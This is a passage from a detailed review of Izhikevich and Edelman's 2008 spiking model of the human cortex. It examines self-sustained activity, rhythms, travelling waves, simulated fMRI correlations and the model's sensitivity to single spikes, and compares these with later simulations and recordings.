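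For the 2006 study he dropped that requirement and used a much smaller network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, each with 100 outgoing connections. Excitatory spikes took between 1 and 20 milliseconds to arrive, and two at full strength were enough to make a neuron fire. He ran the network for 24 hours of model time, which took six hours on a PC. He then used the connections and delays to work out which other cells sets of three neurons could trigger. He found more than 5,000 groups, with an average of 25 neurons each. Groups came and went, but 471 lasted the whole simulated day. *NeuroFlow*, which describes a simulator built on reconfigurable chips, reports a run of the same network that also produced large numbers of groups and took only 1,435 seconds.

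### Whether the groups sustain the activity

The 2006 network did not have to sustain its own activity, because every millisecond the program strongly stimulated one randomly chosen neuron. Each neuron was therefore stimulated about once a second for the whole 24 hours. The groups also accounted for little of the firing. Izhikevich counted a group as active when at least half of its excitatory neurons fired in the right pattern, to within a millisecond. By this standard, each of the 471 lasting groups became active about seven times an hour. This was far more often than in a control that reversed the recorded spikes in time, so the patterns were not due to chance. Even so, he estimated that fewer than 4 per cent of a neuron's spikes belonged to any group's activity, and he described the rest as noise. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the short-lived groups were active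 as often as the lasting ones and that every member of an active group fired.

A group's activity was also brief, typically lasting less than 100 milliseconds. To keep a network active for half an hour, groups would have to trigger others as they ended, or some would have to form loops. Loops are possible in principle, as Izhikevich designed a network of five neurons with 14 groups, two of which had looping activity.

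Whether STDP produces loops is less clear. *Pairwise Analysis Can Account for Network Structures Arising from Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity* (Babadi and Abbott, 2013) found that the conventional rule tends to remove them, more strongly when weakening outweighs strengthening. For example, if two neurons are connected with short delays and A makes B fire, B's spike gets back to A just after A has fired, so the connection from A to B grows stronger and the one from B to A grows weaker. In the 2006 network, weakening outweighed strengthening by 0.12 to 0.10.

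Long delays may protect larger loops. Suppose neurons A, B and C form a ring, and each spike takes 20 milliseconds to reach the next cell. A spike from A comes back about 60 milliseconds later. With the 2006 settings, the weakening effect of A's first spike has by then fallen to about 5 per cent of its maximum. The returning spike can make A fire again and so strengthen the connection from C to A. All three connections could grow stronger in this way.

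The number of synapses per neuron also matters. When a neuron has only a few strong inputs, each one strongly influences when it fires, so STDP has clear timing differences to act on. In another simulated network with 100,000 neurons and a more realistic 10,000 synapses per neuron, one version of STDP produced a stable range of synaptic strengths but no spontaneous structure. The 2008 model has about five times as many synapses per neuron as the 2006 network but far fewer than 10,000, so neither result applies to it directly.

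Izhikevich and Edelman found that activity continued for longer after the minis stopped when STDP had had more time to work. This is good evidence that the changes in the synapses mattered, but it does not show that polychronous groups were responsible, because STDP also changes how many strong synapses a network has and where they are. The 2008 paper gives no count of groups. A more direct test would have been to repeat the 2004 control on the saved state, shuffling the synaptic strengths and then letting the network run without minis. This would have shown whether the activity depended on the arrangement of the strengths or only on their overall distribution.

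### Self-sustained activity without learning

Other spiking networks stay active without learning. Vogels (2005) reviews several in which sparse connections between neurons are enough to produce activity that looks random, without any outside source of randomness. The simulations in *Self-sustained asynchronous irregular states and Up–Down states* (Destexhe, 2008) are the closest comparison to the Izhikevich–Edelman model because they include both a cortex and a thalamus and use neurons derived from Izhikevich's two-variable model.

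Destexhe stimulated between 2 and 10 per cent of the neurons at random for 50 milliseconds and then gave the networks no input or noise. The synapses had fixed strengths and no conduction delays. Polychronous groups depend on differences in delay, so they cannot have kept these networks active.

Whether the activity lasted depended on the types of neuron. In a network of 2,000 cortical neurons, it died within a few seconds if the excitatory cells adapted strongly, meaning that their firing slowed markedly over time, but continued if they adapted weakly. Without low-threshold spiking cells, a cortical network needed at least 1,800 neurons to stay active. When these cells made up 5 per cent of the network, 300 neurons were enough, and at 20 per cent the minimum fell to 100. According to Destexhe, a burst of inhibition sometimes silences almost every cell at once, which would normally end the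 activity, but the low-threshold cells fire as the inhibition wears off and start it again. Thalamic cells also fire as inhibition wears off, and a network of only 20 of them stayed active for as long as he tested it, up to 100 seconds.

He also connected 2,000 cortical neurons to 200 thalamic ones. With strong adaptation, this network alternated between active and silent periods, much as the cortex does in deep sleep. With weak adaptation, it fired continuously.

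Small networks need very strong synapses to stay active without input. In Destexhe's networks, a single excitatory spike could raise the voltage of a quiet neuron by about 11 millivolts, whereas in the 2008 model it usually adds less than 1 millivolt at the cell body. The cortical cells in the continuously active network also fired too fast, averaging 44 spikes per second. Destexhe attributes the high rate to the network's small size and notes that realistic synaptic strengths require at least 10,000 neurons with more than 500 synapses each.

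That is close to what Izhikevich and Edelman found. Their network could stay active without minis only if it had more than 10,000 neurons, and its neurons had just under 500 synapses each. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the threshold reflects a general need for many weak inputs and has little to do with polychronous groups.

Destexhe's results show that a spiking network can sustain its activity without STDP, but the 2008 network may still have needed it, because its synapses were weaker than his and its low-threshold cells were inhibitory, whereas his low-threshold cortical cells were excitatory. Izhikevich and Edelman tried other initial synaptic strengths, and the activity still died out. Most likely, their untrained network was outside the range of conditions in which activity can last, and half an hour of plasticity moved it into that range.

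### How long the activity can last

Self-sustained activity may always be temporary. Destexhe cites theoretical and simulation work in which its expected lifetime grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In a large network, that lifetime can be longer than any practical simulation, so nobody can tell from running one whether the activity would ever stop.

Exponential growth can also look like a sharp threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that activity lasts one second with 5,000 neurons and ten times longer with every additional 1,000. It would then last about 17 minutes with 8,000 neurons and almost 28 hours with 10,000. A researcher who watched for half an hour would conclude that the network needs somewhere between 8,000 and 10,000 neurons to sustain activity, although nothing special happens at any particular size. This may explain the 10,000-neuron threshold in the 2008 paper.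 The run shows only that activity survived for at least the 30 minutes after the minis stopped, far longer than the second or so it lasted in untrained networks.

### What "spontaneous" means here

Neuroscientists usually call brain activity spontaneous when it occurs without a stimulus, even though a resting brain still receives signals from the body and has many sources of noise, including miniature postsynaptic potentials (minis). Izhikevich and Edelman use the word more strictly, to mean that only the network's own spikes affect it during the run. They acknowledge that no living brain meets this condition.

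The activity still depended on earlier input. Half an hour of random input had set the strengths of the synapses, and without it the activity would have died out. Because that input was noise, the network had no experience of objects, sounds or anything else outside it. Izhikevich made the same point about his 2006 network, whose groups of neurons he thought might serve as memories. He wrote that without coherent input, the network formed random memories unrelated to any earlier experience.

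## Measuring the firing rates, rhythms, waves and slow correlations

Izhikevich and Edelman measured the model's self-sustaining activity in four ways. They counted the spikes of single cells, added up simulated field potentials to find rhythms, tracked how spikes spread across the cortex, and converted the activity into a simulated fMRI scan. They compared each result with published recordings, mostly by noting that the two were similar, and gave no statistic for how similar they were.

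### Firing rates

Pyramidal cells and non-basket inhibitory cells typically fired two or three times per second. Their spikes looked like a Poisson process, in which the chance of a spike doesn't depend on when the last one came. Basket cells averaged 7 spikes per second in layers 2/3 and 4. They averaged 8 in layer 6 and more than 20 in layer 5, where the rate sometimes rose above 60.

For comparison, Izhikevich and Edelman cite Swadlow's 1994 recordings from the motor cortex of awake rabbits. By their account, pyramidal cells in a living cortex fire a few spikes per second, slowest in layer 2/3, and basket cells fire tens of spikes per second, fastest in layer 5. The model's basket cells also fired fastest in layer 5. The absolute rates match less well, because only the layer 5 basket cells reached tens of spikes per second.

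Basket cells fired faster than pyramidal cells, which is also unsurprising because the model gives basket cells fast spiking parameters. Wiring can also make inhibitory neurons fire faster. Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, simulated 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex with 4.13 million neurons. The inhibitory neurons generally fired faster even though all the neurons had identical intrinsic properties. Both causes are present in the 2008 model, and we cannot separate their effects using the firing rates alone. The layer 5 peak is more informative, because the basket cells in every layer are of the same fast spiking type, so the difference between layers probably comes from their inputs.

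The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean, is a better test of irregularity than whether spiking "looks Poissonian". It is 0 for a perfectly regular cell and 1 for a Poisson process. Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues (2024) calculated it in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* for a model of one human hemisphere with 3.47 million neurons. The values clustered around 0.8 in their first version, but were spread widely around 1 in recordings from the medial frontal cortex of 13 epilepsy patients. Spikes with either distribution would look irregular on a plot, so a visual check could easily have missed the first version's error.

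### Rhythms in the whole network

To look for rhythms, Izhikevich and Edelman added up the simulated local field potentials from every location in the cortex. The strongest rhythms in the total were delta, at 1 to 3 cycles per second, and alpha, at about 10. Delta is typical of sleep and alpha is typical of an idle human cortex, so it is unclear from this mixture which state the model most resembles.

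Cells firing almost at random can produce a strong rhythm in the field potential because it combines many cells, so a weak tendency that they share adds up while their independent fluctuations mostly cancel. If 10,000 cells all fluctuate by the same amount and every pair has a correlation of only 0.01, the shared fluctuations in their sum have about 100 times the variance of the independent ones. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a 2024 model by Johanna Senk and colleagues, covering a 4-by-4-millimetre patch of cortex, in which weakly correlated cells produced highly coherent field potentials.

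Basket cells often fired 20 to 25 milliseconds apart, which corresponds to 40 to 50 cycles per second, and they generated strong local gamma rhythms. A cell that averages 7 spikes per second can take part in only about one gamma cycle in six. Gamma almost disappeared when Izhikevich and Edelman averaged over an area about a centimetre across, because different places were at different points in the cycle.

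A sum of four sine waves shows why. Imagine four patches of cortex that oscillate 50 times per second with equal strength, each 5 milliseconds behind the one before. A full cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so each patch is a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, behind its neighbour:

sin θ + sin(θ − 90°) + sin(θ − 180°) + sin(θ − 270°) = 0

The first and third terms are always equal and opposite, as are the second and fourth, so the total is zero. The same 5-millisecond delays have much less effect on slower rhythms, because 5 milliseconds is a smaller fraction of a longer cycle.

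| Rhythm | Cycles per second | Lag between neighbouring patches | Strength of the average, compared with one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 2 | 3.6° | More than 99% |
| Alpha | 10 | 18° | 94% |
| Beta | 20 | 36° | 77% |
| Gamma | 50 | 90° | 0% |

Real phases are less regular. If 100 patches had random phases, their average would typically have about a tenth of a single patch's amplitude.

This agrees with a common finding that gamma is weaker in EEG and recordings of the brain's magnetic field than in recordings from electrodes inside the brain. It is a modest success, since any network with local gamma rhythms at mixed phases would show the same thing. Gamma can still affect a simulated fMRI signal. *Simulated local field potential (LFP) and blood-oxygen-level dependent (BOLD)*, a published figure with its method, shows one way to calculate both signals. The method adds up the currents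 in all the neurons to get the field potential, so opposite currents cancel. For the fMRI signal, it adds up the power of each neuron's current, which is never negative, so nothing cancels.

### Why regions had different rhythms

The strongest rhythm varied between regions. Izhikevich and Edelman found strong beta activity, at about 20 cycles per second, in the regions that correspond to the motor and somatosensory areas, which control movement and process touch. They already knew that simpler spiking networks can produce delta, alpha and gamma rhythms, so those rhythms are weak evidence about whether the human anatomy matters. The regional differences are better evidence. Since every area has essentially the same local circuit, they concluded that the differences must come largely from the white-matter connections between areas.

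The argument works only if nothing else differs between regions, but at least two other things do. Regions differ in the strength of their synapses, which plasticity had altered during the preparatory hour, partly in response to random input. They also differ in their position on the folded cortical sheet and in their connections with the thalamus.

A control run could test whether the wiring is responsible for the beta activity. The modeller would reassign the long-distance connections to random areas, keeping the number of connections per neuron and the overall distribution of delays, then repeat the preparatory hour and measure the rhythms again. If the wiring is responsible, the beta activity should weaken or move. A second run, with the original wiring and a different sequence of random input, would show whether beta returns to the same regions. Izhikevich and Edelman do not report whether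 beta appeared in the same areas with each of their two brain scans. Three extra runs would have taken roughly a week of computing.

Schmidt and colleagues similarly varied the strength of the connections between areas in their macaque model. They compared the power spectrum of the simulated spikes, which gives the strength of each frequency, with the spectrum recorded from 140 neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex. With weak connections, the simulated spectrum was flat, and the sum of its squared deviations from the recorded one (on a logarithmic scale) was 793. At an intermediate strength, slow fluctuations appeared and the sum fell to 44. With very strong connections, it rose to 2,180. Long-distance connections can therefore change the rhythms within an area, which makes the 2008 explanation plausible. But the experiment covered only one area and did not test where beta should appear.

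Even a successful control would show only that wiring is enough to produce regional rhythms in a model. In a real brain, the motor cortex's distinct local circuit may also contribute to its beta activity.

### Travelling waves

When Izhikevich and Edelman plotted the spikes on the cortical surface, they saw waves of activity that appeared in various places, spread and died away. The waves were up to a centimetre across and moved at about 0.1 metres per second. They considered these waves similar to those in slices of cortex and in the visual cortex of anaesthetized rats, but acknowledged that waves in monkey motor cortex and turtle visual cortex were faster.

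Izhikevich and Edelman divided all lengths in the model by four, and they do not state in the main text whether the wave measurements refer to the reduced cortex or to a full-sized one. If they refer to the reduced cortex, the equivalent waves in a human brain would be up to 4 centimetres across and travel at 0.4 metres per second. If they refer to a full-sized cortex, the waves in the model were no more than 2.5 millimetres across and moved at 0.025 metres per second. In both cases a wave takes a tenth of a second to cross its own width, so this crossing time is safer to compare.

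Multiplying the wave speed by four is appropriate if the modellers shortened every axon along with the cortex. If the local axons kept the reach they have in a cat, waves that spread through them already cover realistic distances and need no conversion. *A hybrid biological neural network model for solving problems in cognitive planning* summarizes evidence for fast waves at a few tens of centimetres per second, including waves in the motor cortex of awake monkeys. The converted speed of 0.4 metres per second would fit that range, but it would no longer be close to the speeds in slices and anaesthetized rats, which the 2008 paper names as the best matches.

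Later work has made it easier to compare the model with awake brains. *Traveling waves in single cortical regions* (Muller and Sejnowski, 2018) explains that early studies found waves under anaesthesia, and that researchers long believed the waves disappeared in awake animals, until new methods could detect brief patterns in noisy data. *Measurement of propagating waves from local field potentials and unit activity* (Muller, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2014) reports intermittent spontaneous waves in the temporal cortex of an awake human and the primary visual cortex of an awake monkey. Their speeds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, the same as the conduction speed of the horizontal fibres within the cortex. The model's speed falls within this range on either choice of scale, at the bottom if it is 0.1 and near the top if it is 0.4, although a range this wide is easy to match.

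In his 2009 lecture abstract, *Large scale model of the human brain*, Izhikevich claimed that the model's rhythms and waves also resemble those recorded in humans. The 2014 recordings support him on wave speed better than anything the original paper cites.

The width of the waves is harder to check, because a common type of electrode array covers only about 4 by 4 millimetres, too little to contain a wave a centimetre across. Voltage imaging can cover the whole cortex of a mouse. *Cortex-Wide Dynamics of Intrinsic Electrical Activities* (2021) reports that spontaneous waves in the mouse cortex follow many different paths and that single waves rarely sweep across all of it, which resembles the scattered waves in the model. The mouse waves also tended to start in similar places in different animals, and those places were related to regional differences in gene expression, cell density and wiring.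 The model includes only the differences in wiring, so mapping where its waves begin would be a useful test.

The model's waves are also difficult to compare with many recordings because they consist of spikes, while the recordings show waves in field potentials, and the two do not always coincide. Yan, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Traveling waves along the cortical depth reflect structured synaptic inputs*, found field-potential waves running through the depth of two visual areas in macaques but no corresponding waves of spiking. In turtle cortex, *Sequentially activated discrete modules appear as traveling waves in neuronal measurements* (2024) traced field-potential waves to separate groups of cells that fired one after another. In monkey motor cortex, however, spiking has closely followed the speed and direction of the field-potential waves. *Iso-orientation bias of layer 2/3 connections*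 (2026) avoids the mismatch by converting its simulated activity into the signal an electrode would pick up, blurring it across space, and comparing the speed of the resulting waves with recordings from cats. Izhikevich and Edelman calculated local field potentials to study rhythms and could have used them to study the waves as well.

Networks with much simpler anatomy also produce waves. EBRAINS reports that Senk's group built on an earlier model that covered less than a square millimetre and had no waves. Waves appeared in the 4 by 4 millimetre version, where nearby neurons are more likely to connect than distant ones. *Spontaneous traveling waves naturally emerge from horizontal fiber time delays* (2021) attributes such waves to the time signals take to travel along local fibres. The study compared simulated firing rates, irregularity and wavelengths with recordings from awake marmosets,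 and included a shuffled simulation as a control. Waves in the 2008 model are therefore reasonable evidence that its local connections and delays behave realistically, but they hardly test the long-distance tracts from the human scan.

### Slow correlations and the simulated fMRI scan

The long-distance wiring affects the last measurement, slow correlations, more directly. When people rest in a scanner, their fMRI signal fluctuates slowly, and it rises and falls together in some distant regions. The posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere towards the back, belongs to one such group of regions, the default mode network. Fox and colleagues (2005) found that the signal in this network tended to rise when it fell in a second network, which is active during demanding tasks. Researchers call such opposite fluctuations anticorrelations.

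Izhikevich and Edelman followed the same procedure. They calculated an fMRI signal for each point on the model's cortex, kept only the fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second, and correlated every point with a "seed" region in the position of the posterior cingulate. Some regions had positive correlations with the seed and others negative ones. The two authors concluded that the map resembled human results and contained several anticorrelated clusters. (These clusters change over tens of seconds, so they cannot by themselves establish a dynamic core, which has to form within fractions of a second.)

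A fluctuation of 0.01 cycles per second completes only six cycles in ten minutes of simulation, and over so few cycles unrelated signals can appear correlated by chance. The 2008 model could at least run long enough to study fluctuations this slow, whereas Pronold and colleagues analysed 10 seconds of simulated activity and had to estimate fMRI correlations from much faster fluctuations.

#### The dispute over the global signal

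Breathing, heartbeat and head movements affect the fMRI signal throughout the brain. To reduce their influence, many researchers average the signal over the whole brain to get the global signal, then subtract from each point's signal the part that correlates with it. The 2005 study did this without examining how it affected the anticorrelations.

The effect is easy to derive. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the signal in region i, measured from its own mean, and g the average over all regions. The procedure replaces x<sub>i</sub> with

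r<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>g, where β<sub>i</sub> = cov(x<sub>i</sub>, g)/var(g)

Since g is the average of all the x<sub>i</sub>, the β<sub>i</sub> average exactly 1, and the corrected signals add up to zero at every moment. Whenever one region is above zero, the others combined must be below it, so some correlations must be negative. For example, if three regions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, every pair has a correlation of −0.5 after the correction.

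In 2009 a group led by Kevin Murphy published this problem and advised against global signal regression. Michael Fox's group confirmed the mathematics but defended the procedure, because several features of the anticorrelated networks did not follow from it. Murphy and Fox later wrote *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017) together. They agree that the procedure forces some correlations to be negative, but it does not determine which regions these involve or whether the same pattern recurs across people. Some studies have found anticorrelations without using the procedure. *Functional connections between and within brain subnetworks under resting-state* (2020) also cites newer evidence of a reproducible anticorrelation between the default mode network and networks involved in attention, though it lists the large differences between individuals as an unsolved problem.

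Whether the dispute affects the 2008 result depends on whether Izhikevich and Edelman removed the global signal, which is unclear. The main text describes calculating the signals, filtering them and correlating them with the seed, but does not mention removing the global signal. However, Izhikevich and Edelman say that they followed Fox's study, which did remove it. If they left it in, the anticorrelations came from the network rather than the correction, but they compared uncorrected simulated data with corrected human data. If they removed it, some negative correlations were guaranteed, and only their locations count as evidence. The usual reason for removing the global signal is to correct for heartbeat, breathing and head movement, which a simulation does not have.

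Running the analysis with and without removing the global signal would settle this. Fasoli, Coletta and colleagues (2026) did so in *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model*, using a much simpler model of the mouse cortex with one excitatory and one inhibitory unit in each of 34 regions. In both the model and real mice, nearly all correlations were positive before they removed the global signal, and anticorrelations appeared in similar places afterwards. Other models have produced anticorrelations without this correction. For example, the simulation by Schmidt and colleagues had a negative correlation between frontal areas and the primary visual cortex.

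### How much the resemblance supports

Izhikevich and Edelman wrote that features of normal brain activity "emerged spontaneously", which is fair in that they did not program a wave or give any cell a 10-cycle rhythm. The model's ingredients are enough to produce these features, but the brain may produce them differently, and several also occur in networks without human anatomy. The regional beta rhythm and the fMRI map are better tests of the human wiring because each concerns particular places in the cortex.

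A fair test of the fMRI map needs a measure of how well the model agrees with the data, and baselines to compare it with. One baseline is the wiring alone, which can predict part of the fMRI pattern because connected regions often have correlated activity. Another is how well people match one another, since brains differ and a model shouldn't be expected to match one person better than other people do. Later modellers have reported such comparisons, mostly by correlating all the simulated connections between areas with the measured ones.

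| Model | Agreement with fMRI data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, macaque | 0.44 with the average of six monkeys; 0.39 with individual monkeys | Wiring alone: 0.34 with the average. One monkey with another: 0.31 |
| Pronold and colleagues, human | 0.33 in the version they selected; up to 0.47 with weaker connections between areas | One person with another: 0.63 |
| Fasoli and colleagues, mouse | 0.55 before removing the global signal; 0.57 after | After allowing for the wiring (global signal not removed): 0.40 to 0.47 |

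The macaque model predicts the fMRI pattern better than its wiring alone does, but the improvement is moderate, from 0.34 to 0.44. The 2008 model took its wiring from a human scan, so part of the resemblance in its fMRI map may come directly from that scan and depend little on the model's neurons. The mouse result after the global signal was removed is an especially good test, because Fasoli's group had fitted the model only to the uncorrected data.

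Measuring the human model reveals mismatches that a general resemblance to brain activity would hide. As Pronold and colleagues strengthened the connections between areas, the correlation with the fMRI data rose to 0.47 and then fell abruptly to 0.33. At the same point, the irregularity of the spikes and the absolute size of the fMRI correlations suddenly came much closer to the measured values. No setting was best on every measure, so they chose the one that suited most measures, and reported that some groups of cells still fired far too much or hardly at all.

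They also criticize the 2008 model for using the same average number of synapses per neuron in every area and for reducing that number so much, which probably alters the correlations between cells. Izhikevich and Edelman could not have detected this effect from the comparisons they published, because a map can look right even when the underlying correlations are too strong or too weak.

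## Adding or removing one spike

Without input or minis, the model is deterministic, so two runs from the same saved state should produce exactly the same spikes. Izhikevich and Edelman could therefore add or remove one spike, run the model again and attribute every later difference to that change.

### Two runs from the same state

Izhikevich and Edelman made one pyramidal neuron in layer 2/3 of the frontal cortex fire an extra spike and compared the result with an unaltered run. Their main measure was again the summed local field potential. The two traces looked alike at first, but within a few hundred milliseconds they no longer resembled each other. They also plotted the spikes that occurred in only one of the runs. The extra spike added some later spikes and removed others, and these changes spread until they had altered the firing of every neuron.

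On average, the altered trace took 400 milliseconds to differ from the original by one standard deviation. Two unrelated traces with the same standard deviation, σ, typically differ by about 1.4σ, because the variance of the difference between them is 2σ². A gap of one standard deviation is therefore about 70 per cent of the typical gap between unrelated traces.

Removing a spike had the same effect as adding one, and the neuron's location and type made no significant difference. The main text doesn't give the number of spikes tested or the spread around the 400-millisecond average, so a modest effect of cell type could have gone unnoticed. Larger networks diverged faster, although Izhikevich and Edelman did not study this in detail. They also tried a smaller disturbance, a single extra excitatory input at a cell body. This often had no effect, even on the neuron that received it, and when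 it did, the effect took longer to spread.

### Chaos and how fast it grows

Izhikevich and Edelman ran this test to find out whether the activity was chaotic. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but a tiny difference in its starting state grows until it affects everything. One example is to take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by 10, discard the digit before the decimal point and repeat. Starting with 0.1234567 and 0.1234568 gives almost equal numbers for several steps, but after six steps they are 0.7 and 0.8. The gap has grown a millionfold, and it can't grow much further because both numbers must stay between 0 and 1.

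The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures the average rate of this growth. If d<sub>0</sub> is the initial distance between two states and d(t) is the distance after time t, then for a very small d<sub>0</sub>

d(t) ≈ d<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup>

Small differences grow if the exponent is positive and shrink if it is negative. In the example, each step multiplies the gap by 10, so λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per step.

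Izhikevich and Edelman did not calculate an exponent, but their result allows a rough estimate of how fast the change spread. If the number of affected neurons grew exponentially from one to a million in half a second, it multiplied by e (about 2.7) every 36 milliseconds, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. If each altered spike took 10 milliseconds to cause the next ones, it would have to cause about 1.3 of them on average. With almost 500 synapses per neuron, each synapse would need a chance of roughly 0.3 per cent of passing the change on.

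The growth can't have been exponential throughout, because it begins with a handful of separate spikes and must slow down when few unaffected neurons remain. The number of affected neurons is also a different quantity from the distance between two states, so the figure of 36 milliseconds is only an illustration.

#### Why a small input can disappear

An extra spike is also larger than the very small disturbances that the Lyapunov exponent strictly describes. A network can absorb those and still diverge after a whole spike. The textbook pyramidal cell, which rests at −60 millivolts, shows how a small disturbance can fade. Near rest, raising the voltage by 1 millivolt produces an opposing current of about 14 picoamperes. With a capacitance of 100 picofarads, and ignoring the slower recovery current, the difference decays with a time constant of about 7 milliseconds. After 20 milliseconds, only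 about 0.06 millivolts remain.

The model's pyramidal cells fire only two or three times per second, so the effect of most inputs has largely faded by the next spike. Any remaining difference may shift that spike by less than one time step of the program, in which case other neurons receive it at the same moment in both runs. This is probably why a single extra input often had no effect. The test shows that the network is chaotic in the practical sense that one spike can change activity throughout the network, but it doesn't establish a positive Lyapunov exponent.

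#### The same test in a more detailed circuit

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, ran a similar test on the Blue Brain Project's circuit of 31,346 rat neurons. They kept the random numbers that control the circuit's noise the same between runs, then added one spike to a layer 4 pyramidal neuron. They did this with 20 different neurons, and the altered runs diverged from the originals.

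They also tried a much smaller disturbance, a current of 1 picoampere lasting a tenth of a millisecond, which they applied to every neuron. On average, only 108 neurons had any change in their spike times, and most of the altered spikes moved by less than 0.05 milliseconds. Typically about a quarter of a second passed before any neuron gained or lost a spike, but in the end these runs diverged as completely as the others. (Differences in rounding between computers are small disturbances too, which matters to anyone who tries to rerun the 2008 model.)

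Fixing the random numbers had the side effect that an extra spike at a synapse used up a number and so changed the outcome of the next spike there. Nolte and colleagues repeated the test with synapses that used no random numbers and got similar results. They also recorded all the spikes from one run and played them back to each neuron separately, so that no neuron could affect the others. An extra spike then caused only a small, brief change. The divergence therefore depends on neurons passing the disturbance to one another.

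They found that size had less effect than in the 2008 model. When they surrounded the circuit with six others, for a total of about 220,000 neurons, the rate of divergence hardly changed. Only neurons near the edge of the original circuit diverged noticeably faster, because they received additional synapses. The larger versions of the 2008 model may likewise have diverged faster because their neurons had more inputs, but Izhikevich and Edelman do not say whether the number of synapses per neuron increased with size.

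#### Chaos and stability in theory

Theorists including Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky (1996, 1998) had already suggested that networks of neurons are chaotic. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky studied balanced networks, in which strong excitation and strong inhibition almost cancel. A neuron in such a network stays close to its firing threshold and fires when its input fluctuates upwards, so a slight change in input can decide whether it fires.

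Chaos is one explanation for irregular activity in the cortex. Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex*, instead explain patterns of variability in sensory areas by stable dynamics around a single attractor, a state to which activity tends to return after a disturbance. The two accounts can both be right, because average firing rates may return to their previous level after a disturbance even if individual spikes never return to their original times.

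Irregular spikes do not require noise either. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a network whose output neurons follow fixed rules and can sustain their activity without external noise, yet fire almost like independent Poisson processes. The 2008 model also fired irregularly without any noise.

### Two readings of the result

Izhikevich and Edelman wrote that they were unsure how to interpret the network's sensitivity. It could mean that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and researchers should consider only statistical patterns of firing, or that every spike of every neuron helps shape the state of the brain.

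These conclusions are compatible, because one concerns information and the other cause and effect. A spike can change all later activity without leaving a trace of itself that another neuron could detect. If each of a million neurons can reorganize the whole network with one spike, the reorganization does not identify the neuron responsible. For the same reason, sensitivity to single spikes does not by itself give the network the many distinguishable states that a dynamic core needs.

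To show that single spikes carry information, one would have to show that some other part of the system can recover and use that information, not only that two runs diverge. Experiments on living animals provide evidence on how far the effects of a single spike spread and whether anything can detect it.

### One extra spike in a living rat

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated how many further spikes one extra spike causes in a rat's barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers. They multiplied the number of neurons an excitatory neuron connects to, about 1,500 according to anatomical studies, by the chance that its spike makes a given one of them fire.

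To estimate that chance, they recorded from 40 pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of anaesthetized rats and injected brief pulses of current. The effect of one pulse was too small to see, but it emerged when they averaged over many. In one cell, a pulse of 25 picoamperes raised the probability of a spike in the next 5 milliseconds by 0.004. Over all 40 cells, the probability rose by 0.061 for each picocoulomb of charge. Published recordings suggested that a typical connection delivers 0.31 picocoulombs, which gives:

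0.061 × 0.31 ≈ 0.019 extra spikes per connection

0.019 × 1,500 ≈ 28 extra spikes in total

The estimate of 28 further spikes per extra spike is uncertain by plus or minus 13, but even the low end is far above one, so the disturbance should grow. If every extra spike caused 28 more, there would be about 17 million after five rounds. Growth slows well before then because extra excitatory and inhibitory spikes start to reach the same neurons and partly cancel.

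The group tested the estimate in ten further experiments. They triggered single spikes in one neuron and recorded its neighbours using a probe with 16 recording sites. They had predicted that each neighbour's firing rate would rise by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes per second. In the first 10 to 20 milliseconds it rose by 0.03 to 0.065, and the cumulative effect remained statistically significant for more than 100 milliseconds.

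In real cortex, the chance of an extra spike at each connection is 1.9 per cent, about seven times the rough figure for the 2008 model, and each neuron has about three times as many connections. The model may therefore underestimate how fast a disturbance first spreads. The comparison is loose because the model's figure is an average over the whole period of growth, including the slowdown at the end.

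#### From amplification to a rate code

London and colleagues concluded that the cortex must be very noisy. They calculated that the continual amplification of small changes makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts between trials with identical stimuli. To fire at a precise time despite this variation, a neuron needs a large, fast rise in voltage. In their recordings, a rise steep enough for 1-millisecond precision occurred in each neuron about once every 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). They therefore thought that the cortex mainly uses a rate code, which carries information in the number of spikes rather than their exact timing.

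This is a problem for Izhikevich and Edelman's explanation of how their network stays active. They attribute it to precisely timed, polychronous activity, which London's group named as one of the schemes that would need such rises. But the group acknowledged two weaknesses in its argument. First, large, fast rises may be more common in awake animals. Second, precisely timed inputs to a dendrite can produce a precisely timed spike without a large voltage change at the cell body beforehand, though researchers had shown this only in tissue removed from the animal. Dendrites in the 2008 model can produce their own spikes.

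London's group also gave a more general argument against treating every spike as meaningful. Network activity stays within limits, so if differences grow in some respects, they must shrink in others. The network therefore quickly loses information about its past, and no one can tell from its later activity which extra spike changed it. The University of Cambridge's *Control & Computation in Living Systems* (2025), an engineering exam, reprints the study and includes a question on whether its logic is sound. The argument is convincing for activity long after the spike, but other neurons might use the information before it disappears.

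#### Newer recordings from awake mice

In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) found that the information does exist for a short time. They used light to make single pyramidal neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice and recorded the activity of 100 to 300 neurons around each one. The stimulation lasted 100 milliseconds and usually added between one and seven spikes, so it was often a stronger disturbance than the one in the 2008 test. Across 54 stimulated neurons, about 15 per cent of the surrounding neurons fired more and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. The researchers caution that they probably missed many decreases, which are hard to detect in cells that seldom fire.

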